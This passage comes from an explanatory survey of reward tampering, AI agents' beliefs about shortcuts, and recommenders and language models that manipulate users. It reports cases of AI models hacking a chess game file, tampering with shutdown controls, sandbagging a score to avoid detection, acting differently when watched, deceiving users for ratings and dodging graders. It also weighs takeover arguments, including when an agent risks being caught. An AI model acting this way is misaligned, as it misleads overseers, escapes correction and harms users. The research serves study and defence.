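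Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method relies on the division. He replied that when the same situation occurs many times, there is a natural way to make it, because the mechanisms are what stays the same each time. He added that a reflex reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. Using repetition to make the division works well for a system that someone can run many times in a simulation. It does not settle which of a system's internal states count as beliefs about its influence, and Everitt said that his ideas about systems that are agents in their own right were still half-developed.

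### Changing whether a shortcut is useful

Language models are easier to test in this way, because they can learn about a change by reading about it. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service's budget is running out, and the model has to keep the service from slowing down as a result. It can scale services down and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it has to save a training run from a cost-control shutdown, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls.

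Each task has eight variants, and each model attempted every variant three times, for 1,680 attempts in all. The scoring checks the state of the computer afterwards, so it does not depend on the model's explanation. Models took the shortcut in 86 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Four of the variants bear most directly on why models take shortcuts:

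| Do the rules allow the shortcut? | Does it help with the task? | Does the official route work? | Shortcuts in 210 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 17 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| No | Yes | No | 37 |

Models took the permitted shortcut 17 times when it helped and once when it did not, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that usefulness matters, because a model that took shortcuts out of habit or because it misread the rules would have taken useless ones too. Blocking the official route raised the shortcut rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. Telling models that the task was critical made no difference.

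The models' behaviour during the tasks supports the same conclusion. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found a shortcut aimed at completing the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first, and in 78 it linked the shortcut to the task in its own words. A natural reading is that these models believed the shortcut would complete the task and acted on that belief.

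Still, the files on the computer make this link fairly obvious. The experiment does not show whether a model believes in links that nobody has described to it, such as an effect of its answers on a user's opinions. A designer also has to think of a link before varying it. The comparison describes the models as a group, and there were too few shortcuts to conclude much about most of them individually. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that their variants do not cover every possible cause and that the tests do not reveal a model's underlying goals.

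### Asking a model to draw its diagram

A language model can also write down the links it believes in. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a model builds a causal influence diagram of its task before it acts. The model adds nodes and arrows one at a time, and a program checks the result for errors such as loops. The model's instructions then include a text version of the diagram and a request to consider the consequences of each action. After each step, the model can revise the diagram based on what it has seen.

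The method improved safety, which is its purpose. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, controlled a phone, it refused 80% of risky tasks, 54 percentage points more than with a prompt that asked it to list safety considerations first. On a test with dangerous computer code, it refused 47% of the time, compared with 31% with a safety prompt. The diagram roughly tripled the cost of each action, and some models completed fewer harmless phone tasks because they stopped to ask for the user's consent.

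Revising the diagram mattered most where risks appeared only during the task. In one phone task, the user asks the model to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message, and the messages turn out to be about planning a theft. Removing the revision step lowered the refusal rate on the phone tasks from 80% to 37% but made almost no difference on the code test, where the danger is visible from the start.

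These results show that writing a diagram changes what a model does, but they don't show that the diagram describes what the model already believed. In one experiment, GPT-4o acted on diagrams written by the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and its refusal rate on the code test was the same as when it wrote its own. The diagram seems to work as useful advice, whoever writes it. It can also be bad advice. When Hahm and colleagues hid malicious instructions in what the models read, two of the four models added wrong nodes to their diagrams.

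Other experiments show that models do not always act on what they report. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but still moved that way. An observer who trusted the report would have predicted a different move.

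Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this more systematically with medical diagnoses. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected all of a model's information about the patient, the decision would add nothing to a prediction of whether the patient had the condition. The decision did improve the prediction in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though usually only slightly for the stronger models. Compared with using the stated probability alone, adding the decision reduced the prediction error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

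A related study, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), tests whether a single underlying number can account for a model's answers and actions across many differently worded questions. All of this work concerns beliefs about facts, such as whether a patient is ill, but the approach would also apply to a stated diagram. If a recommender draws an arrow from posts to opinions and another from opinions to clicks, its choices should change when it is told, in a separate session, that one of those links is gone. If they don't, it isn't acting on that diagram. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs and still pass, as Yamin and colleagues point out about their own tests.

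## Agents that can alter the channel their reward comes through

An agent can be right or wrong about the causal link that produces its reward. Designers want the agent's utility to depend on some state of the world, but the agent receives only a signal about that state. The signal comes through a *reward channel*, meaning the sensors, programs and people that turn events into reward. An agent that can influence this channel may be able to get reward without bringing about the state the designers want.

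### Two explanations of the same reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to alter the channel its reward comes through. Their main example, explained in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring how good the world is. A camera films the box, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward. The box is always right, so any problem must come from the channel.

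Let *B* be the number on the box, *C* the number the camera sees, and *R* the reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

world hypothesis: *R* = *B*

signal hypothesis: *R* = *C*

While nothing blocks the camera, *B* and *C* are equal and both hypotheses fit every reward perfectly. More data of the same kind will never change the agent's relative credence in them. But the agent can separate them by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera:

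| | Box | Camera | Reward if the world hypothesis is true | Reward if the signal hypothesis is true | Actual reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing in the way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Paper with "1" on it | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The agent gets a reward of 1, which refutes the world hypothesis. The agent can't see the box during the test, so it has to know that a sheet of paper does not change what the box displays. Otherwise it could conclude that the box's display had changed to 1.

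No test could favour the world hypothesis in the same way, because the reward always comes from the end of the channel. Cohen and colleagues conclude that an agent can never rule out that its designers wanted it to obtain the reward itself.

### What the test costs the agent

The agent has a reason to run the test only if it expects to gain more than it risks. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, the test uses up one step and earns nothing, and *N* steps remain afterwards. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent can then leave the paper in place and earn 1 per step. With credence *p* in that hypothesis, it expects to gain 0.4*pN* from the test and to lose 0.6, so the test is worthwhile if

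*p* > 1.5 / *N*

An agent that plans further ahead is much more likely to test how its reward works. If it cares about only five more steps, it needs a credence above 0.3 to run the test, but with a thousand steps left, 0.0015 is enough.

This calculation leaves out the people who run the agent. Suppose they notice the test with probability *q* and switch the agent off, so that it earns nothing more. When many steps remain, the test is worthwhile only if

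(1 − *q*) × (0.6 + 0.4*p*) > 0.6

If *p* is 0.5, *q* must be below 0.25, and if *p* is 0.1, *q* must be below about 0.06. Extending the future no longer helps, because it increases the loss from a shutdown as much as the gain from tampering. For a far-sighted agent, the risk of being caught matters more than the lost step.

Cohen replies, in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little. It may not need to experiment at all. If glare makes the camera misread the number, and the agent has some other way of knowing what the box showed, it can use the accident to distinguish the hypotheses.

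### Six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen sets out the argument as six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of information.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the world hypothesis.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of the reward channel.
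6. It can beat less capable opponents at any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will run the test and then try to maximise the number the camera records. Adding the other two makes the outcome catastrophic. The agent can always make its future reward slightly safer by using more energy to protect the camera, and Cohen and colleagues argue that it would eventually leave people no energy to live on.

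The assumption about forming hypotheses can fail for narrow tasks, because training may produce a policy that does the task well without working out what earns reward. Cohen accepts this but replies that many valuable tasks require an agent to discover its goal as it goes. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it could then tamper with that observation.

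Rational planning isn't inevitable either, and Cohen says he has designed an agent that lacks it. He has also worked on a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result any plausible model predicts and so avoids radically new actions. But he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce rational planners unless someone deliberately prevents it.

The assumption about bias fails for a chess program. "Winning earns reward" is a far simpler explanation than one that involves a planet, a computer and a way to interfere with it, so the program would never test the second. Cohen replies that an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers can represent the signal hypothesis with little added complexity.

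Designers could try to bias the agent against the signal hypothesis by covering the camera and pressing a button that marks the resulting rewards as invalid. The agent could then believe that reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This is more complicated than the original signal hypothesis, while the world hypothesis stays as simple as before. Cohen considers it an open question whether enough steps like this would make an agent ignore the signal hypothesis. This assumption seems the least secure of the six because it depends on which explanations are simple for a particular learning system.

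A short-sighted agent is unlikely to have experiments available that sacrifice little reward, as the calculation with five steps shows. Cohen agrees and recommends short-sighted agents as one way to avoid the problem. The drawback is that people also want agents for long projects.

It may also be impossible for an agent to get lasting control, since even large groups of people have failed to take over the world. But Cohen thinks that an agent with a wide range of actions, such as talking to people, probably has some route to control. He suggests that designers could close those routes by sealing the agent in a room with its operator and having it care only about rewards it receives before the operator leaves.

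Finally, people could use other AI systems to contain the agent. Cohen replies that if these guards also maximise reward, the agent can offer them as much reward as they want to do nothing. This reply does not apply to guards that pursue something other than reward. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Guards of that kind might therefore refuse the offer.

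### Whether trained systems aim at reward

The argument concerns agents that try to maximise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objects that training a system with reward need not produce such an agent. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts away some trash. The robot is probably processing information about trash at those moments, so training strengthens its tendency to seek out trash and put it away.

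If the robot later learns how the button works, it could press the button itself. But it has learned to pursue tidy rooms rather than button presses, and it can predict that rewarding itself for pressing the button would train it to stop tidying. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.

Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that accompanies reward, so selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward. If the robot gets reward exactly when it puts away trash, training cannot favour wanting reward over wanting tidy rooms. He also points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people do not make that their goal. Cohen thinks this comparison understates what training can do. Evolution is slow and selects only on the basis of real lives, whereas a training algorithm can also test a policy on imagined situations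 in which it could achieve the usual goal without getting the reward, or the reverse.

Some learning algorithms provably end up maximising reward, but Turner argues that the proofs do not apply here because they require the agent to try everything, including pressing the button. If the robot pressed the button by accident early in training, the reward would make the robot more likely to press it again. He therefore advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. His argument covers only methods that adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment, and he agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would seize control of its reward.

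Another post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, describes a network that does use reward as information. The network repeatedly chooses between two options, only one of which gives reward. If the rewarded option changes, a simple network needs more training to switch. A network that sees its past rewards can switch after about five failures, even though its weights no longer change. This supports Cohen's claim that some agents treat reward as evidence of what to do, but it does not show that such an agent would tamper with the reward if it could.

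Turner's objection shows that training a system with reward does not necessarily make it desire reward. Finding out whether a given system does requires experiments. His essay also leaves open what happens when designers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, which may already have been trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders.

### Where tampering appears in the diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows which parts of the reward channel an agent might gain by influencing. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw one diagram for tampering with the reward function and another for tampering with its inputs. The two can be combined in a simplified form:

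- *A* is the agent's action and *S* the resulting state of the world.
- *L* is the way the sensors turn that state into an observation *O*.
- *D* is the feedback that trains the reward function *F*.
- *R* is the reward that *F* computes from *O*.

The designers want the agent to earn reward along the path *A* → *S* → *O* → *R*. But three other paths also lead to reward:

| What the agent tampers with | Path | Example |
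| --- | --- | --- |
| The reward function | *A* → *F* → *R* | Rewriting the program that computes reward |
| The feedback | *A* → *D* → *F* → *R* | Avoiding a user who would correct the reward function |
| The inputs | *A* → *L* → *O* → *R* | Putting a picture in front of the camera |

By the path test, the agent may therefore have an instrumental control incentive on *F*, *D* and *L*. When the feedback comes from people, the path through *D* also runs through what they see and think. As with any path, the incentive may be absent for some parameter values. For example, Everitt and colleagues note that the agent has nothing to gain if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

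A small grid world illustrates the paths. In it, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the reward function starts with the signs reversed, so the agent gets 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects the signs. The agent can also step on two special squares, one that reverses the sign for rocks and one that reverses the sign for diamonds.

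Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. After visiting the user, the agent can earn at most 1 per step, by delivering the diamond. If it avoids the user, it can earn 2 by delivering the rocks. If it also changes the reward function so that diamonds count as positive, it can earn 3 by delivering everything. So even if the agent couldn't reach the special squares to change the reward function, it would still have a reason to avoid correction.

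In another version, the agent sees four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds onto its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and going to the goal area. The pictures also block the agent's view, which is a disadvantage if it needs the camera to find its way. The incentive to use the pictures is stronger if the reward function has its own camera, because the agent can then fake that camera's input without blocking its own view.

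An agent can get undeserved reward without tampering if the reward function assigns too much reward to some state, since the agent can go to that state without altering the channel. Whether an action counts as tampering also depends on what the designers intended. In the grid world, stepping on a special square is an ordinary move, and it counts as tampering only because the designers regard those squares as part of the reward function and assume that the agent will stay off them.

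A designer who believes the agent cannot reach its reward program may leave out the arrow from *A* to *F*, and the path test will then miss the incentive. But *F* still has value of control, so reward functions and sensors are worth protecting even when nobody knows how an agent could reach them.

Removing these incentives means changing what the agent optimises, for example by having it judge future outcomes with its current reward function or by collecting feedback on actions it has not taken.

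### Why utility over the world is not enough

An obvious solution is to make utility depend on the world instead of the signal. If the agent's utility were the number on the box, holding a sheet of paper up to the camera would gain it nothing and deprive it of information. The agent might still seek power to raise that number, but it would no longer have a reason to interfere with what the camera records.

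But a program can only calculate utility from data inside the computer, not from the box itself, so the designers have to find the part of the agent's model that represents the box. Everitt and colleagues examine a proposal by Bill Hibbard in which the reward function takes as input the agent's *belief state*, a summary of the agent's inferences from its past actions and observations. They conclude that this prevents tampering with the inputs only if the reward function interprets the belief state correctly. Otherwise, the agent can earn reward by getting into belief states that the reward function misinterprets.

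Interpreting the belief state once may not be enough. Suppose the pair (0.9, 0.1) means that the agent is 90% confident that the task is done, and the reward increases with the first number. If further training swaps the order of the two numbers, the same reward function will reward the agent for being confident that the task is not done, which reverses the agent's goal even though nothing in the world has changed.

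The agent's model may also lack the right variable. Training a model to predict the camera's view favors representing the box only if that improves the predictions. Representing the box may help if the camera is sometimes blocked and later cleared, because the number on the box then helps to predict the camera's next view. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about the fake diamonds, arguing that a model that tracks the real diamonds will make better predictions because the agent can remove the pictures.

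Even if the model contains the right variable, the designers face the same problem as the agent. Suppose they find two internal variables that have always matched the number on the box. One may represent the box and the other the camera picture, but the designers cannot tell from past data which is which. They could cover the camera and see which variable changes. However, this tests only one way the picture can stop matching the box, and a capable agent may find others.

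Another approach is to have the agent treat feedback as evidence about an intended reward function that it cannot influence. The designers have to specify how the feedback depends on that function, because the agent never observes the function and so can't learn the relationship from data. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual assumption, that people choose roughly in line with their goals, does not describe feedback the agent has corrupted. An agent that makes this assumption may learn the wrong goal from such feedback.

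### Language models that exploit their tests

Language models have already tampered with how their success is judged. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, a model had to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine it could not beat. Philip Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs.

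Editing the file makes sense only if its contents determine who wins, so o3 probably believed they did. This doesn't show that o3 wanted reward, because it had been instructed to win and may have counted an altered board as a win. Since o3 couldn't win fairly, the experiment also doesn't show whether it would have preferred hacking to an honest win.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested more directly whether models act on beliefs about their graders. They took copies of o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained these copies further on invented documents. Some copies read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and others read the reverse. In the test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor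 and breaking it to finish a coding task. The models broke the promise at these rates:

| Saved copy | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This comes close to an intervention on the model's subjective causal model, because the copies differ only in what the documents taught them. A habit of finishing tasks would not depend on what the grader rewards. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have broken fewer promises in the first column than in the second. The late copy broke more in the first, so its behaviour depended more on its beliefs about the grader than on those about the leadership.

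Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, and to a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards what the grader supposedly preferred was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version trained to cheat. Together with the o3 results, this is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce models that try to satisfy their graders. Turner had argued that this is not the default outcome.

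The results do not show that these models would tamper with a grader. In the promise test, the model changed its own behaviour to suit the grader and did not interfere with the grader itself. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. They also gave the models beliefs about the grader, so the results do not show what the models believed before.

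Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos model. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If its stated reasoning was accurate, it believed both that the answers would raise its score and that a high score could lead to detection. In the box example, the risk of detection keeps an agent from running a test that would otherwise be worthwhile.

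The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, which ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These figures include both tampering with the scorer and other violations, such as deleting another team's files to free up space, so they do not measure reward tampering alone.

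A low cheating rate may also depend on whether a model thinks someone is measuring its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs began the prompt with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the older Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Still, they suggest that Fable 5.2's cheating rate in an obvious test may understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

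## Systems trained on the responses of people they influence

When a system's reward comes from clicks, likes or ratings, it depends on people's beliefs and preferences. The system may then get more reward by changing the people who judge it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that this is possible even if the system acts only once. People read a post before they like it, and reading it can change their mood. Giving raters an AI assistant that warns them about misleading answers does not remove this causal path, because the answer still affects the rating through what the rater thinks. The system may now also get more reward by misleading the assistant.

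A path shows only that an incentive is possible. One needs separate evidence that actual systems change people, that they get more reward by doing so, and that they represent the link between the two.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) use the term *user tampering* for a recommender that manipulates its users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. They presented the work at a workshop in 2021, when platforms such as Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning for recommendations.

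A typical recommender of this kind sees only a record of past recommendations and clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans show with an example why a causal diagram needs more than that record. Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's interests, which recommendations can change. This creates the path

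recommendation → later interests → later clicks → reward

so an instrumental control incentive on the user's interests is possible.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward by changing a user's interests. The system *exploits* user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This second definition compares the results of two training processes, so a system can satisfy it without representing anyone's interests.

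They then trained an agent on simulated users. The agent makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user clicks on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Whenever left-wing users see a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises by a random factor, up to a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists' click probabilities do not change.

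The agent learned a three-phase strategy through Q-learning. It spent most of the first quarter identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mainly showed posts from the opposing side, which got few clicks but made the user more partisan. After that it mostly showed posts from the user's own side. With centrists, it instead showed what they already liked. The strategy also generalized to types of user that were absent from its training.

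A short calculation shows why the agent polarises users early. Showing a right-wing post to the strong left user costs 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. If the post multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by *p*, the agent gains 0.4(*p* − 1) clicks on each of the *n* posts that follow. Ignoring the maximum, this is worthwhile if

*p* − 1 > 0.75 / *n*

With 20 posts left, an increase of about 4% is enough. With five left, the increase has to be more than 15%.

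But Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the agent earned only about as much total reward as a simple policy that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks to the source with the best record. About a third of the simple policy's random posts would also have come from the opposing side, so it probably got some of the benefit of polarisation by accident.

The simulation supports the claim that if polarising users leads to more clicks, a standard learning algorithm can discover this from clicks alone. It can't show that polarising real users leads to more clicks, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect into the simulation. They based it on research in which seeing opposing views made some social media users more partisan, but describe their version as greatly simplified. The simulated users never get bored or leave, and nothing outside the platform changes their minds.

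Kasirzadeh and Evans also considered the remedy mentioned earlier, which rewards the system for the clicks predicted from the user's initial preferences. But if the user later became interested in politics on their own, the system would keep recommending content as if their interests hadn't changed. Anyone designing such a remedy must decide whether the user's old or new preferences should count.

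### Which preferences should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) made this decision explicit in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by writing the reward as *R*_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), where *s* is the state, *a* the action, *s*′ the next state, and θ the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and the same event may get a different reward under a different θ, so the designers have to choose which θ to use for judging each step.

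Each of the obvious choices has a counterexample:

| Preferences that count | Counterexample |
| --- | --- |
| Those the person has at each moment | Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. |
| Those the person had at the start | Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, so a therapy chatbot encourages them even if he would later have questioned them. |
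| Those the person has at the end | Alice asks for help with eating healthily. The system soothes her worries about her health instead, and she ends up content with fast food. |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Derek longs to be a poet but would never become one unprompted. The system pushes him into it, and he hates the life. |

In Bob's case, the first conspiracy video earns −100 because he still dislikes such videos, and each later one earns 100. Three videos earn 100 in total, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training language models on human ratings is closer to using the person's final preferences, because raters judge an answer after it has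 affected them.

Derek's case is also a problem for using initial preferences. If only his original ambition counts, the system gains nothing by changing what he wants, but becoming a poet changes him anyway. Carroll and colleagues therefore define an incentive to influence more broadly than the path test does. Under their definition, an objective creates one if every optimal policy makes preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing, even if the difference is only a side effect.

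The formal model cannot represent a reason to ignore the conspiracy theorist's preferences, even if ignoring them seems obviously right. If the videos were piano lessons, which a child dislikes at first and later loves, the rewards could be exactly the same, yet many people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right objective may depend on facts that the model leaves out. Designers could pick the preferences they consider correct, but they were hoping to avoid making that judgement.

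Making the system short-sighted helps only in some cases. Carroll and colleagues prove that if a system can change a person's preferences once and permanently, and the average reward after the change is higher than the system could ever get without it, a long enough planning horizon makes the change worthwhile. A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others. For example, clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so only a short-sighted system would choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

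Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious objective, under which the system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Bob's two sets of preferences conflict over the videos, so the system must do nothing. That seems right for Bob, but the same rule would forbid the piano lessons. Each of the eight objectives they compare either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in some cases.

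This shows that no objective on their list works everywhere, but one could still work for a particular product. For example, a tutor that changes what its students find interesting may raise few objections under any of these objectives. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Language models trained on user feedback

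Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their users for free, which makes them attractive for training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model would learn from them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, received ratings and trained on the conversations with especially good or bad ones. There were four settings:

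| Setting | What tended to earn a good rating | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful desire that the user already had | To encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Hiding the error from the user | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice about a harmful step, such as trying smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the step |
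| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. However, only the booking and advice settings require the model to change what users believe or do. In the other two, it gets good ratings by telling users what they already want to hear. The advice setting most resembles the recommender that inflames users' opinions to get clicks, and Williams and colleagues call its feedback unrealistic.

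They then tested whether a few susceptible users would be enough for the model to learn harmful behaviour. In the therapy setting, they made some users "gameable" and gave them a background suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users gave good ratings only for good advice. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while advising everyone else appropriately. This happened even when the background did not describe the gameable users as gullible. Encouraging harmful behaviour in everyone would have lost the model good ratings from the other 98%, so it got the best ratings by distinguishing between the two groups.

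This makes the behaviour hard to find. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but barely helped in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to discourage users from booking by asking questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

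The larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Training over as many as ten steps did not make the behaviour worse, but Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The main weakness is that no real person took part. They reply that, given the 2% result, only a small minority of real users would need to give this kind of feedback for the harmful behaviour to emerge. This is reasonable for the therapy setting, but the model must also be able to recognise that minority from what they write, and real users may be harder to tell apart than simulated ones.

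El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. Compared with the untrained models, the trained ones produced more harmful content in 18 of 20 comparisons. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one version of Qwen, whose posts beat those of the original model 57.5% of the time. But a version of Llama also won more often while its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so deception was not necessary for success. (For sales and elections, the headline figures in the abstract combine gains and harms from differently trained models.)

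El and Zou also checked one result with human participants, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The model had learned to appeal to buyers, and misrepresentation can explain little of this, because it appeared in 2.6% of the descriptions after training and 2.3% before.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added user ratings to the reward. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers felt that something was off. The company began withdrawing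 it three days later.

This fits the prediction that training on ratings favours agreeable answers, but several things changed at once, so the ratings may not be the main cause. The ratings may also have rewarded the model for matching users' opinions rather than changing them.

Training on real users' reactions can also reward a system for avoiding judgement. The software company Cursor retrains its coding model Composer on users' responses as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the training process discarded any example with a broken command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits. Neither behaviour required Composer to change what users wanted. Cursor noticed both problems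 and corrected the reward.

### How easily opinions move

Whether a system gains by changing people's opinions depends partly on how hard those opinions are to change. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters in the United States. The participants first used a custom chatbot for four weeks so that they would get used to it and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, participants in one of these groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

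| | Covert argument for eight weeks | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero, partly because the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. But rarity explains only part of the difference. Among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic heard the argument more often but were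 no more persuaded.

The mentions were also short. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing probably contributed too, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The shift in opinions fell from 0.168 standard deviations at first to 0.101 three weeks later.

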